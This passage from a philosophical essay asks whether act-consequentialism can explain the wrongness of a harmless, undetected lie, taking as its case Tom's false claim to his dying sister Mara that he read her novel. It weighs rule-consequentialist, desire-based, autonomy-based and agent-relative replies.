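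Mill had come close to this. He wrote that an intelligent person will sometimes see that an act belongs to a class that would do harm if people generally practised it, even though the act itself might do good, and that this is the ground of the obligation to abstain. Pickard-Cambridge's question about general condonation was the wrong one for an act-utilitarian to ask about a single breach, but it is close to the one Hooker's theory requires us to ask.

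Under Hooker's theory, it hardly matters that nobody can discover Tom's lie. Everybody brought up under a code knows what it permits, so a code that allowed hidden lies would affect people who never detected one. Liberman mentions in a note Páll Árdal's similar point that people die happier if they know that others generally keep deathbed promises. A dying person can also take more comfort in what relatives say if relatives don't generally lie to the dying.

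Hooker's argument is about promises. Keeping a promise is often a nuisance, so people will look for ways out. If the code let them break any promise that did no good, they would too often persuade themselves that theirs was one of these. Hooker says people who are promised something need to know that those who made the promises don't have "much room for talking themselves into believing" such things. The argument also applies to lies, because someone tempted to lie usually wants to believe that the lie will do no harm and never come out. If the code made an exception for such lies, a great many people would think it applied to them.

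Hooker can also say that Tom wronged Mara. He holds that the rule about promises gives rights to particular people, and that breaking a promise wrongs only the person who received it. The best rule about lying might likewise give the hearer a claim against the speaker. That claim wouldn't depend on whether this lie harmed Mara or how it affected Tom's character, so this account explains her complaint better than anything the act-consequentialist has offered.

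Liberman worries that Hooker's argument would also rule out breaking promises in an emergency. If people are so good at talking themselves out of promises, they will also be too quick to decide that a more important duty has come up. Applied to lies, the argument would rule out lying to the murderer who asks where your friend is.

Hooker has a good answer, at least for lies. Suppose a lie that saves a life gains 1,000 units and a needless one loses 15. An exception for saving lives would still be worth having if people told sixty needless lies for every one that saved somebody, because the needless ones would lose only 900 units. An exception for lies that gain 10 units would do more harm than good if people told even one needless lie for each useful one. Liberman also suggests that a more permissive rule might work if other people punished those who misused it, but the code would need this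 safeguard for undetected lies, and nobody can punish those.

### An exception for lies that are truly undetectable

Critics usually complain that rule-consequentialism amounts to what J. J. C. Smart called "rule worship". If we have rules because they make people's lives go better, it seems irrational to follow one when you know that breaking it would do more good. Tom knows, by stipulation, that the lie will please Mara and hurt nobody. Telling him that a different code would have bad effects if other people adopted it doesn't seem to give him a reason to be honest with her.

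Hooker can reply that the theory doesn't rest on an overriding commitment to producing the most good. Liberman quotes him as saying that any plausible moral theory must accommodate the idea that promising "creates duties to do things other than maximize good". Someone who starts from that idea doesn't contradict himself by telling Tom to pass up ten units. But the idea is very close to Ross's starting point, and an act-consequentialist who rejected it in Ross will reject it here too.

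The critic might instead try to improve the code by forbidding all lies except those that are truly undetectable and harmless. If everybody applied this rule perfectly, the person with 100 temptations would gain 100 units instead of none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Hare's distinction between the good that comes of people actually doing what a principle says and the good that comes of their accepting it and trying to follow it. A principle that permitted adultery when a marriage was breaking up anyway might do better than a flat prohibition if people observed it exactly, but worse in a world with many would-be seducers who are good at making excuses.

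The exception for lies is worth having only if more than 60% of the lies people tell under it are genuine cases, because six genuine cases gain 60 units and four mistaken ones lose 60. Of the case-by-case liar's 30 lies, 10 were genuine cases. The drawbacks of teaching the exception would raise the threshold further. People would also have little chance to improve with practice, because a hearer who sees through a kind lie will often say nothing.

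Adding ever more precise conditions to the rule won't solve the problem. Liberman describes the old worry that a rule-consequentialist who keeps adding exceptions will end up agreeing with the act-consequentialist about every case, and Hare accepted that rules of unlimited detail have this result. Hooker avoids this result because complicated rules take more effort to internalise, and at some point the added effort outweighs the benefit of another exception. An exception for "truly undetectable" lies is short enough to teach, but a speaker can't check whether it applies. In practice people would follow the much worse rule "lie when you think you won't be found out".

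These are all facts about human beings, and the critic can change them. Imagine people who never misjudge whether a lie will stay hidden and do no harm. The exception would cost them nothing in mistakes. It might still make kind answers worthless, which is the contractualist's reason for rejecting such a rule, but that depends on how often the answers happen to be true. If hardly anybody in Tom's position had done the reading, his answer would tell Mara almost nothing, she would get little pleasure from it, and the ten units would largely disappear. But if nine out of ten had done it, she could still be 90% sure, and most of the pleasure would survive. (Keeping the exception secret would avoid the difficulty, but hardly anyone could then internalise it.)

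Among such people, Hooker's theory would permit Tom's lie if most brothers read their sisters' novels, and might forbid it if few did. Someone who thinks Tom owed Mara a true answer would find it strange for that obligation to depend on what other brothers have read.

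## The reply that a false belief is itself a harm

Mara spent her last weeks believing something false about her brother. If that belief alone made her life worse, the lie harmed her, and premise 1 is false.

### What you don't know

In *Death*, Nagel (1970) describes a man whose friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely to his face. If what you don't know can't hurt you, none of this is a misfortune for him as long as he doesn't suffer from it, nor would it be a misfortune for a dead writer if everyone came to believe that his brother had written all his books. Nagel finds these conclusions drastic and asks what assumptions lead to them.

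Someone who accepts the saying has to hold that betrayal is bad because finding out is painful. Nagel thinks this is backwards. In a 1979 version of the essay, quoted in *Death does not harm the one who dies*, he writes that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy "because it is bad to be betrayed". If the betrayal had not harmed the man until he heard of it, it would be hard to see why he was so upset.

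Nagel traces the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you to the assumption that whatever is bad for a person must be a condition he is in at a particular time, as pain is. Suppose a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian satisfies all his remaining wants. He doesn't mind his condition, which is much the same as it was when he was three months old. It is still a severe misfortune for him, because of what he used to be and what he could have become. Nagel concludes that a person's history and possibilities matter as well as his present state, and that some misfortunes, including deception and betrayal, consist of a person's relations to things outside his mind. Some can occur outside his lifetime, so that breaking a promise made to a dying man injures him after he is dead.

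The brain injury case doesn't take the argument that far. The injured man misses years of conversation, work and friendship that he would have enjoyed, so someone who cares only about experiences can agree that he is much worse off. The argument depends on the betrayed man, who misses nothing of that kind. But readers who recoil from his case may be reacting to how badly his friends behave rather than to how badly his life is going, as a critic who believes in harmless wronging would say.

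### The experience requirement

The saying is a loose version of what philosophers call the experience requirement, the claim that nothing can be good or bad for a person unless it affects that person's experience. It follows that if two lives feel the same to the people living them, neither life is better for the person living it. Hedonists have to accept this, because pleasure and pain are feelings. Mara's last weeks would have felt the same to her if Tom had read the novel, so a hedonist has to say they would have been no better for her.

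John Martin Fischer changes Nagel's example so that the betrayed man cannot find out about his friends. In the original he could, so perhaps we judge him harmed only because we are thinking of that risk. In Fischer's version, the friends get someone called White to watch over him and prevent him from ever learning of the betrayal. White never has to do anything. Fischer thinks the man is harmed all the same.

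David Suits, defending the hedonist side, compares this with firing a gun. Firing a gun carelessly is risky, but with enough precautions it is no longer careless. Betrayal is risky too, and Suits thinks that once White is on guard "there is no betrayal after all", though there may have been an attempt at one. This is hard to believe. Friends who mock you in secret are still disloyal even if they hire a good enough guard, and Tom's answer is still a lie even if it is well hidden.

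*Death does not harm the one who dies* offers hedonists a better explanation. Betrayals usually lead to suffering, so the word "betrayal" has picked up a frightening association, which we mistake for something bad in every betrayal. The paper also points out that Nagel's judgement about the betrayed man denies hedonism, so it won't persuade hedonists. That seems right, but the hedonist's explanation won't persuade anyone else either, because it gives them no reason to think that the association fully explains why betrayal seems bad.

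A more promising defence starts from the question of which beings can have well-being. Van der Deijl argues in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare* that a theory of well-being should answer this question as well as say what well-being consists in, and that the two answers should fit together. Most people think that only beings with experiences can fare well or badly. If well-being is entirely a matter of experience, a stone has none because it has no experiences. But if things outside experience can also make a life better or worse, we need some other reason for excluding stones.

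But someone who thinks that well-being consists in getting what you want can instead say that a stone has no well-being because it has no wants. Well-being may require a mind even if some parts of it are not in the mind, just as you have to own a house to suffer a burglary but needn't be at home when it happens.

### Wanting not to be mistaken

In *Deception and the Desires That Speak against It*, Fehige and Wessels (2019) develop a theory of this kind and apply it to false beliefs. The theory, which they call desire-based ethics, is a form of act-consequentialism. It concerns intrinsic desires, which are desires for something for its own sake. Such a desire is fulfilled if the thing desired is the case and frustrated if it isn't, whatever the person believes. A person's welfare is the fulfilment of these desires, taking into account their number, strength and duration. The value of an outcome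 depends only on how much welfare each person has in it.

One of their examples is close to Mara's story. A dying woman makes you promise, in secret, to get her novel published after her death. According to hedonism, publishing the book does not benefit her, because she has already had all the pleasure she will ever get from the promise. According to the desire theory, it does benefit her, even though she is dead, because she wanted the novel to come out and not merely to believe that it would.

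Applied to Mara, the argument runs as follows.

1. Mara desires, for its own sake, not to have a false belief about whether Tom read her novel.
2. She has a false belief about it.
3. So one of her intrinsic desires is frustrated.
4. The frustration of an intrinsic desire makes a person's life go worse.
5. So Mara's life goes worse.

None of these steps involves anything that the belief causes. If a woman wrongly thinks the shops are still open and walks into town for nothing, her belief causes a harm, the wasted trip. Mara's harm instead consists of her belief together with her desire not to hold it. Fehige and Wessels say that such a belief "co-constitutes" the badness.

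They think that most people, most of the time, want not to be wrong about most things, though these desires are usually implicit. The claim is easier to accept in Mara's case because she asked. She presumably also wants a true belief about the matter, and the lie frustrates that desire too, since her belief can't be both true and false. If Tom had changed the subject, he would have left her without the truth but wouldn't have given her a false belief, so the theory can explain why lying is worse than saying nothing.

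The reply can also account for a harm that seemed to be missing from the story of Tom and Mara. Shiffrin writes about hearers who are curious about something that doesn't affect their welfare. Fehige and Wessels deny that such hearers could exist, because anyone who wants to know something and is told a falsehood instead is worse off for that reason alone. If they are right, it was a mistake to infer that the lie didn't harm Mara just because none of her decisions depended on it.

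One possible compromise is that a frustrated desire is bad for you only if you believe it is frustrated. Fehige and Wessels reject this because, on their theory, what counts is that you desire the thing. The compromise would also make the desire not to be mistaken very peculiar. You don't think a belief is false while you hold it, so the frustration of this desire couldn't be bad for you until you had stopped being mistaken.

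### Childlessness and frogs

One objection is that the argument proves too much. Many people want children for their own sake, so childlessness would be part of a harm in the same way that false belief is. Fehige and Wessels accept this. They never meant to give false belief a special status, and they think desires with the same structure should count in the same way.

The argument may also seem to prove too little, because it protects only people who want the truth. Its proponents accept this as well. They write that insisting on truth where nobody wants it would be to "idolize truth", and they regard the theory's sensitivity to what people want as an advantage.

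They sketch an argument that the desire not to believe falsely may not be optional. Suppose that to believe there is a frog in front of you is to have a mental picture that tends to appear when, and only when, a frog is there. Anyone with that belief then tends not to picture frogs that aren't there, and so tends not to believe falsely that one is there. Suppose also that, for humans, tending to do something is desiring to do it, as a person who tends to eat chocolate desires chocolate. Then someone who falsely believes there is a frog also desires not to believe this falsely. The same reasoning applies to any belief, so every false belief would frustrate a desire.

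Fehige and Wessels don't defend this argument, and they suspect that it fails somewhere. The most likely place is the step from tendencies to desires, since people tend to forget names without desiring to. Even if the argument works, it doesn't show how strong the desire is. If people have this desire only because having any belief involves it, it might be so weak that frustrating it hardly matters.

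### Knowledge as a good, and ignorance as a harm

Ideal utilitarians can reach a similar conclusion without relying on what Mara wants. Moore counted knowledge among the goods, and Rashdall included intellectual activity. Ross, their main opponent, also listed knowledge as good in itself, along with virtue, pleasure, and the allotment of pleasure to the virtuous. In *The Nature of Goodness*, a chapter of his 1939 book, he argues that knowledge is better than ignorance and error whether or not people like having it. If its value depended on their liking it, we would have to admit that ignorance may have been good in some forgotten age when people preferred it.

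It isn't clear how much of this good Mara loses because of the lie. Ross says the good is the mind's activity in pursuit of knowledge, and that this activity is good to the extent that it follows the principles of logic. Mara reasons well when she concludes from her brother's sincere-sounding answer that he read the book, so if the value lies in thinking well, the lie leaves most of it intact.

Moore's view fits Mara's case better. He thought that a true belief has little value by itself but can add a great deal to a larger whole, so that admiring something beautiful is worth much more if the thing really exists. Whether Tom finished a manuscript is trivial, and few people would think that one more true belief about it improves the world much. But Mara takes pleasure in what she thinks her brother did for her, and on Moore's approach, that pleasure could be worth far less than if he had done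 it.

In a recent draft, *Ignorance and the Harm of Death*, Hofweber (2026) argues that some ignorance harms people more deeply than a frustrated desire would. Not knowing how many leaves are on the tree outside your office does you no harm. But the parents of a missing child sometimes feel relief when someone finds the body, although the discovery ends any chance that the child is alive. Hofweber thinks their relief makes sense only if not knowing was itself very bad for them. A drug that removed their desire to know would make them feel better, but it wouldn't remove what they were suffering from.

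Hofweber tentatively suggests that we each live by something like a story of our own life that includes the people close to us, and that we need to know how the story goes. Mara's question seems to belong to that kind of story, since she wants to know what her brother thought of something she spent years on. But parents of missing children suffer because they are aware that they don't know what happened to their child. Mara thinks she knows her brother's opinion, so she is more like parents who have been falsely told that their child is well. Hofweber holds that people can be harmed without experiencing it, but the evidence about missing children concerns parents in torment, so it gives only limited support to the claim that Mara's ignorance harms her.

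### How much the false belief costs

In the equal version of the case, the reply works if the false belief makes Mara's life even slightly worse, because honesty then has the better outcome and act-consequentialism implies that the lie is wrong.

In the ten-unit version, the size of the harm matters. Suppose that, leaving aside the harm of the false belief, the lie gains ten units all at once when Mara hears the answer, and that being mistaken then does her half a unit of harm a day. If she dies a week later, the mistake has done 3.5 units of harm, and the lie is still 6.5 units better than honesty. If she lives for 20 days, the lie and honesty are equally good. If she lives for another ten years, the mistake does more than 1,800 units of harm, and the lie is far worse than honesty. This implies that Tom should be honest with a healthy sister and lie to a dying one. Some people will find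 that plausible, but those who think he wronged Mara on her deathbed don't usually think he would have done nothing wrong if she had died sooner.

The consequentialist could avoid this by making the harm larger, say 400 units however long the mistake lasts. But people are constantly wrong about things they would like to be right about. A man who misremembers which of his late parents chose his name would then be harmed as much as Mara would have been if she had caught Tom lying and spent her last weeks grieving over it. Any increase in the harm assigned to Mara's false belief would also apply to these ordinary mistakes.

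The critic can also offset the harm with extra pleasure, as before, and that pleasure needn't be about the novel. The lie might put Mara in such a good mood that she enjoys her supper and an hour of music on the radio. The supper and the music are real, so her enjoyment of them isn't pleasure in an illusion, which a follower of Moore might say is worth so little that more of it wouldn't help.

### People who would rather not know

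Even Hofweber allows that it may be better not to know what your friends say behind your back. This is a problem for anyone who uses Nagel's betrayed man to show that false beliefs are bad for us. His false belief that his friends are loyal may be the only thing protecting him. If something is bad for him, it seems to be their betrayal rather than his false belief.

Suppose Mara would like to think that Tom read the novel but doesn't care whether her belief is true. Fehige and Wessels discuss a similar case, based on an advertisement for the painkiller Anacin-3. The advertisement truthfully stated that hospitals recommended the drug's active ingredient more than any other pain reliever, and many people wrongly concluded that hospitals preferred the brand. Fehige and Wessels change the case so that these people aren't curious about the matter, will never make any decision based on the mistake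 and don't mind how they came to make it. They write that there is then no harm "and thus no wrongness".

The company in that example didn't intend to mislead anyone, but the reasoning also covers Tom. If Mara doesn't care about the truth, his lie doesn't frustrate any desire of hers to know it. Critics can agree that he does nothing wrong if they both understand that she is only asking for a kind word. That is harder to accept if he doesn't know she feels this way and lies to avoid an awkward conversation. The desire theory implies that he is then just lucky and that she has nothing to complain about.

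It may also be unclear what Mara wants. Fehige and Wessels count roughly those desires a person would have after imagining the thing fully and vividly "in a cool hour", and they point out that other people sometimes know these desires better than the person does. Mara might sincerely ask for the truth even though, on cool reflection, she would prefer the comforting answer. Tom could then lie to her on the ground that he knows what she really wants, which is what well-meaning liars generally think.

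An ideal utilitarian avoids these results by holding that false beliefs are bad for people even when they would prefer to have them. But this implies that a dying woman who has asked her family only for comfort is worse off in one respect each time they comfort her with a lie, which many people would find hard to believe.

### An honest mistake

Suppose again that Tom honestly confuses Mara's manuscript with somebody else's. She then has the same false belief for the same few weeks, and it frustrates the same desire. If the harm is the false belief, he has harmed her as much as he would have by lying, yet he doesn't seem to have wronged her.

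The consequentialist can fairly reply that a cook who unknowingly serves bad oysters may make the guests as ill as a poisoner would, and the illness still explains what is wrong with poisoning people. If expected value decides what is right, the honest brother acted rightly because he had every reason to think his answer was true, while the liar knew his was false.

Fehige and Wessels seem less able to give this answer. They discuss Shiffrin's example of Bette, who has breast cancer and for a while deceives close friends about it. In one version she thinks carefully about whether this is justified, and in another she doesn't, but she says the same thing in both, with the same effects on everyone. As they read Shiffrin, only the thoughtless deception is wrong. They can't see how a thought that has no effect on anybody's welfare could make that difference. By the same reasoning, if the liar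 and the honest brother affect Mara's welfare equally, what each had in mind can't make only one of their answers wrong, though it may affect how much we should blame them.

Ross's example of a foreigner who mistakes a remark for a promise is a better test, because you know about his mistake when you decide what to do, so ignorance is no excuse. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, the benefits of either choice are otherwise equal, and public confidence isn't affected. If you didn't do what he expected, you would knowingly disappoint him without breaking a promise.

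A similar example involves lying. Tom is looking at a thriller on Mara's bedside table when she asks whether he ever got to the end. He thinks she means the thriller, and says yes. A moment later he realises what she was asking, sees how pleased she is, and decides not to correct her. Her false belief is the same as if he had lied, so if the badness of that belief is what counts against lying, his silence is as bad as the lie. Most people would think his silence somewhat shabby, but not the same as telling his sister something he knew was false. And if a nurse knew the truth and kept quiet, Mara's desire would be just as frustrated, but it would be odd to say that the nurse had wronged her.

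In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick thought that a person who makes a promise is sometimes bound by a meaning he didn't intend, if most people would naturally have taken his words that way, but he called this a duty "not so much of Good Faith as of Justice". Good faith, for him, concerns the expectations we have intentionally raised in others. Tom might similarly owe Mara a correction because her misunderstanding was natural, without having broken faith with her as a liar would.

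### Wanting people not to lie

The consequentialist can try to repair the reply by appealing to a different desire. Besides wanting not to be mistaken, Mara probably wants her brother not to lie to her, and wants this for its own sake. The lie frustrates that desire, but the honest mistake, the misunderstanding about the thriller and the nurse's silence don't. Fehige and Wessels allow for this in a note, where they say that some ways of causing false beliefs may frustrate people's desire to have the speaker as a friend, though they set such desires aside.

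This is an improvement. It gives the right answers about the honest brother and the nurse, and it works even if Mara doesn't believe the lie. It also supplies the harm to Mara that Chappell's account of wronging requires, so a utilitarian could now say that Tom wronged her.

But people want all sorts of things from their relatives. Suppose Mara wants, for its own sake and just as strongly, that Tom should never leave the church they grew up in. He left years ago and she never finds out. On the desire theory, he has harmed her as much by leaving as by lying. His own reasons for leaving may outweigh that harm, but even if he hardly cared either way, few people would say he had wronged her. Fehige and Wessels can't treat the two desires differently, given what they say about childlessness. To explain why only the lie wrongs Mara, we would need to explain why she has a claim on Tom's honesty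 but not on his religion, and the strength of her desires can't explain that.

Other people's desires cause a similar problem. Mara may have a cousin who cares even more than she does that family members never lie to each other. If the cousin never finds out about Tom's lie either, the theory implies that it harmed the cousin more than it harmed Mara. But if Tom owes anyone an apology, he owes it to Mara.

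Mara may mind being lied to because she thinks a lie would wrong her, as Nagel thinks discovering a betrayal hurts because the betrayal was already bad. A consequentialist can count her desire without agreeing with her reason for it. But suppose Mara becomes convinced that harmless lies wrong nobody, and stops minding them. Tom's lie would then frustrate no desire of hers that he be honest, and anyone who still thinks he wronged her needs an explanation that doesn't depend on what she wants. A consequentialist could say that being lied to is bad for her whether she minds or not, but then the lie, rather than the false belief, would make the outcome worse.

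## The reply that counts autonomy, or the lie itself, among the consequences

If Tom's lie is bad for Mara whether or not she minds it, a consequentialist needs to say why. One answer is that it damages her autonomy. Kantians like Korsgaard hold that we must respect autonomy, but consequentialists can treat it as a good, like pleasure, that an act can produce more or less of, because, as Pettit notes in *Direct Consequentialism Unlimited*, they needn't count only happiness.

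### Adding autonomy to the total

Suppose the value of an outcome is:

value = welfare − aD

D measures the damage to people's self-direction, and a is the weight of each unit of damage. Let a lie like Tom's do one unit of damage. In the equal version, honesty scores 0 and the lie scores −a, so the lie is wrong if a is above 0. In the ten-unit version, the lie scores 10 − a, so it is wrong if a is above 10.

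D is the same whether or not anyone notices the lie. If Mara had found the manuscript still tied with her own string, her welfare would have fallen, but the lie would already have damaged her autonomy. D also doesn't depend on how well Tom lies. On the risk account, a skilled liar had less reason to be honest than a clumsy one, and this formula avoids that result.

The consequentialist has to be careful about what counts as damage, because an honest mistake would have left Mara with the same false belief. Accidents seem able to reduce autonomy too. Martin and Strudler (2012), in *Much Ado About Truth*, imagine that you fall into a vat where machines strip away your body and feed your brain the experience of ordinary life. You think you are choosing pancakes for breakfast, but there are no pancakes and you have no mouth. They think your choice is less autonomous than one might like, although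 nobody tricked you. To treat the liar and the honest brother differently, the consequentialist would have to count only damage that people do on purpose. But then D no longer measures how well people direct their lives, and starts to look like a count of the wrongs people do to one another.

### Whether an idle lie does any damage

In a 2005 article, the philosopher Sarah Buss argued that the wrongness of deception and manipulation has little to do with autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) divides her argument into two parts. She points out that manipulators don't usually take away their target's choice, and rely on the target to make one. She also denies that an autonomous person would rationally refuse all such influence, because much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often encourage in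 each other in ways we could fairly call manipulative.

Martin and Strudler restate her main argument in three steps:

1. You act autonomously if you make the choice that you see as justified in the circumstances.
2. Deception doesn't prevent you from making that choice.
3. So deception doesn't undermine autonomy, and whatever is wrong with it must be something else.

They reject the first step because of a case from Kierkegaard's *Diary of the Seducer* that Buss also discusses. Johannes makes Cordelia fall in love with him by deceiving her about his feelings and plans, then abandons her. She thought her decision to love him expressed her deepest values, but the man she decided to love didn't exist.

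Martin and Strudler agree with Buss that people can choose autonomously on the basis of a false belief. Columbus was wrong about where he would land, but he knew he was taking a gamble. Even if he had foolishly trusted an astrologer, the mistake would have been his fault, and the choice would still have been his. They conclude that the deeper your factual error about a choice, the less the choice expresses your autonomy, except where the error is your fault or part of a reasonable gamble.

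This seems right about Cordelia, but the principle concerns choices, and Mara doesn't make a choice based on what Tom tells her. If only choices matter, D is zero and the lie isn't wrong according to the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a broader notion of autonomy, on which false beliefs also reduce autonomy by making people less able to achieve ends they have chosen for themselves. Mara's end was to find out whether her brother had read her novel, so this notion covers her case, much as Pallikkathayil's idea of self-guidance does.

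Martin and Strudler also have an argument about trust that fits Mara's case better. Because Cordelia trusts Johannes, she accepts what he says without checking it, and so lets him decide what she believes. When he abuses that trust, he compromises her autonomy. Mara trusts Tom in the same way. The damage to her autonomy is presumably much smaller than the damage to Cordelia's, but in the equal version any damage is enough to make the lie wrong.

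Another of their examples suggests that D can count too much. A soldier coming home from Iraq asks you to get her husband to the airport without telling him why. You make up a story about needing his help, and he is delighted to find her there. Martin and Strudler find it puzzling that you can deceive an innocent person who trusts you and still not wrong him. He acts on his false belief, which Mara never does, so D should be at least as large for him as for her. A consequentialist can say that his delight outweighs the damage, but most people wouldn't think there was any damage.

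### If Mara had wanted comfort

Suppose that a year earlier Mara had told her family to say whatever was kind when she was dying, true or not. Tom's lie would then respect her decision, and an honest answer would override it. A consequentialist who values self-direction can say that the honest answer would be the harmful one here, which seems sensible.

The case is harder if Mara never gave such an instruction but would have if asked. If what she would have chosen is enough, Tom's lie does not damage her autonomy. But then Korsgaard's thief does not damage yours when he uses your vote for the candidate you would have chosen, and he has clearly taken a decision away from you. The consequentialist therefore does better to count only the choices people actually make, so Tom damages Mara's autonomy even if he guesses her wishes correctly. He could have avoided this by asking her whether she wanted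 the truth, but the question itself would have more or less revealed it.

### One lie against five

A consequentialist who values autonomy will sometimes recommend damaging it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives her more careers to choose from and makes her better at examining her own views. If the manipulation does one unit of damage to her autonomy and the class prevents three, she gains two units overall. Even someone who dislikes the teacher's methods may accept this, because the student both bears the damage and gets the benefit.

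The trade is harder to accept when the benefit goes to other people. Liberman reports Pettit's distinction between promoting a value and honouring it. You promote a value by trying to get it realised as widely as possible, whether by you or others. You honour it by staying committed to realising it yourself, even if that means less of it in the world. Pettit holds that consequentialists promote values.

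Suppose Mara is in a hospice, and five visitors in the waiting room are each about to tell a dying relative a lie like Tom's, which nobody will ever detect. Tom knows he could talk them out of it. But if he answers Mara honestly, they will have a long conversation about the novel, and the visitors will have gone in before he comes out. If he says he read all of it, she will smile and fall asleep, and he will reach the waiting room in time. The effects on everyone's welfare are the same either way.

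The loss is a if Tom lies and 5a if he is honest, so he ought to lie. Giving autonomy more weight only strengthens the case for lying, since the lie is better by 40 units when a is 10 and by 400 when a is 100.

Many people will think that Tom should tell Mara the truth anyway. If they are right, there is an agent-centred restriction on lying. Portmore, in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions*, defines this as a rule against doing a certain type of act even to prevent two or more other people from each doing a morally comparable act of that type.

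A consequentialist can reply that Tom should lie, because each of the five relatives has as much at stake as Mara. If the six patients didn't know which of them was Tom's sister, each would have a one-in-six chance of hearing a lie if he lied and a five-in-six chance if he didn't, so they would all presumably want him to lie. If his lie would stop five thousand others, hardly anyone would tell him to be honest.

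This is a strong reply, and a critic should probably accept what it implies about which outcome the six patients should hope for. It is less convincing as an account of what Tom owes to whom. Mara can complain about Tom if he lies to her, but if he is honest, the five patients have little to complain about in him, though they can complain about their own visitors. The formula leaves out this difference because it treats his lie to Mara and a stranger's lie to someone else as equal losses.

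### Counting the lie itself

The consequentialist could instead count the lie itself as bad. Utilitarians usually think of an act's outcome as what the act causes, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now standardly include everything that would be the case if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. Ewing, for instance, held that breaking a promise is intrinsically bad.

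If each lie makes the outcome worse by b, then Tom's lie is wrong in the equal version, even though it leaves nobody worse off. The consequentialist therefore rejects premise 2 of the objection, and doesn't need to settle whether an idle lie damages autonomy. The lie makes the outcome worse even if Mara doesn't believe it. An honest mistake isn't a lie, so b doesn't apply to it.

Liberman explains that Peter Railton objected to a similar suggestion about promises. Railton thinks consequentialists should explain moral facts in terms of non-moral goods, such as pleasure and friendship. Keeping a promise isn't such a good, because it is good only when it shows something like loyalty or integrity. Liberman suggests that a consequentialist might trace its value back to non-moral goods such as trust between strangers or a personal relationship. That may work for promises in general, but Tom's hidden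 lie doesn't reduce anyone's trust or visibly harm his relationship with Mara.

This ranking still implies that Tom should lie to Mara to prevent the other five lies, since one lie subtracts b from the total value and five subtract 5b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about promises. It seems wrong for Abe to break a promise to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs, but if broken promises are bad in themselves, two are worse than one, other things being equal.

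### Worse for Tom than for the nurse

A consequentialist who wants to forbid Tom's lie can let the ranking of outcomes differ from one person to another. Amartya Sen introduced this kind of morality in the early 1980s under the name "evaluator relativity", and Regan soon replied in *Against Evaluator Relativity*. James Dreier points out that it is fitting for me to care more about my children's safety than about your children's, and for you to do the opposite, without either of us making a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the idea to promises. In its example, Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises that he doesn't have for Bert's and Carl's.

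Suppose, then, that Tom should count his own lie as ten times as bad as anyone else's.

| What makes the outcome worse | Tom lies and the five don't | Tom is honest and the five lie | What Tom should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to anyone's autonomy | −a | −5a | Lie |
| Anyone's lie, counted equally | −b | −5b | Lie |
| Anyone's lie, with Tom's own counted ten times | −10b | −5b | Tell the truth |

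Only the agent-relative ranking in the last row forbids the one lie that prevents five. A nurse who knows about all six plans has no special responsibility for any of them, so she should hope that Tom lies, even though he should refuse.

*Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* argues that a consequentialist can forbid such lies while holding that value is the same for everyone, as long as agents assess outcomes in the first person. Tom would then compare "I lie" with "five other people lie", which still gives his own lie a special place in his reasoning.

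If Tom's own lie counts ten times as much as anyone else's, he should still tell it when it would prevent eleven lies by other people. Portmore contrasts theories that weigh an act against what it achieves with Robert Nozick's side-constraints, which forbid certain ways of treating people whatever this would achieve, at least short of catastrophe. Many people will be glad that the number of lies prevented can eventually matter. The weighting is more awkward if Tom himself would otherwise tell the five other lies tomorrow. His lie today then counts as 10b and tomorrow's lies as 50b, so he should lie to Mara now. To avoid this result, the ranking would have to depend on the time as well as the person.

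*Non-Compliance Shouldn't Be Better* (2019) describes a further problem. A moral theory shouldn't imply that everyone has more reason to prefer the outcome of everyone acting wrongly to the outcome of everyone acting rightly. But suppose that four people can each tell a lie that gives someone 5 units of good, and that each counts their own lie as a loss of 10 and anyone else's as a loss of 1. Each should refuse to lie, because the loss of 10 outweighs the gain of 5. Yet if all four lie, each counts a gain of 20 and a loss of 13 (10 for their own lie and 3 for the others'), for a total of 7. If nobody lies, the total is zero, so all four should prefer the outcome in which they all act wrongly.

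### Whether this is still consequentialism

An agent-relative theory can condemn Tom's lie, but many philosophers would say that it isn't really consequentialist because, as Liberman notes, they regard neutrality between agents as a central and distinctive feature of consequentialism. According to Philippa Foot, consequentialism appeals to people because preferring the worse of two outcomes never seems right. When Tom is honest with Mara, there are five lies instead of one, which is an outcome an impartial observer should regret. Brad Hooker, whom Liberman quotes, complains that agent-relative theories must assume so much that they end up "explaining very little". *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* goes further and argues that agent-relative restrictions can't fit into any theory that grounds all reasons for action in value.

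Such a ranking is also suspiciously easy to build. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how to turn almost any moral theory into a form of act-consequentialism by ranking the outcomes of the acts the theory permits above those of the acts it forbids. For example, a consequentialist who ranks outcomes by whether the agent obeys the Ten Commandments would permit the same acts as someone who thinks we should obey them because God wills it. Dreier concludes that the difference between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is no more important than the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If so, no case, including Tom's, could refute consequentialism, but only because every plausible theory, including Ross's, would have a consequentialist version.

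Ross discusses an early form of this reply in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*. He reports that Georg Katkov, a follower of the philosopher Franz Brentano, tried several ways of bringing promises under the duty to produce the most good. Katkov pointed out that people take risks because they rely on promises, and so may suffer badly if the promiser lets them down. He also argued that we mustn't benefit one person if this might injure the promisee badly enough to make the promisee's life bad on balance. Neither argument applies to Tom's lie, since Mara takes no risk and suffers no such injury.

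Finally, Katkov argued that no duty could conflict with producing the best state of affairs, because "better" just means what it is right to prefer. Ross replied that the principle "choose the better" then means only that it is right to prefer what it is right to prefer. To explain why we should keep a promise, a consequentialist must find some goodness in keeping it that doesn't depend on our having a duty to keep it. Ross later argued that there is no such goodness, because a kept promise is a good thing only if the promiser had a duty to keep it. Similarly, if Tom's lie makes the outcome worse only because lying is wrong, the worse outcome can't explain why the lie is wrong.

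### Preferring and doing

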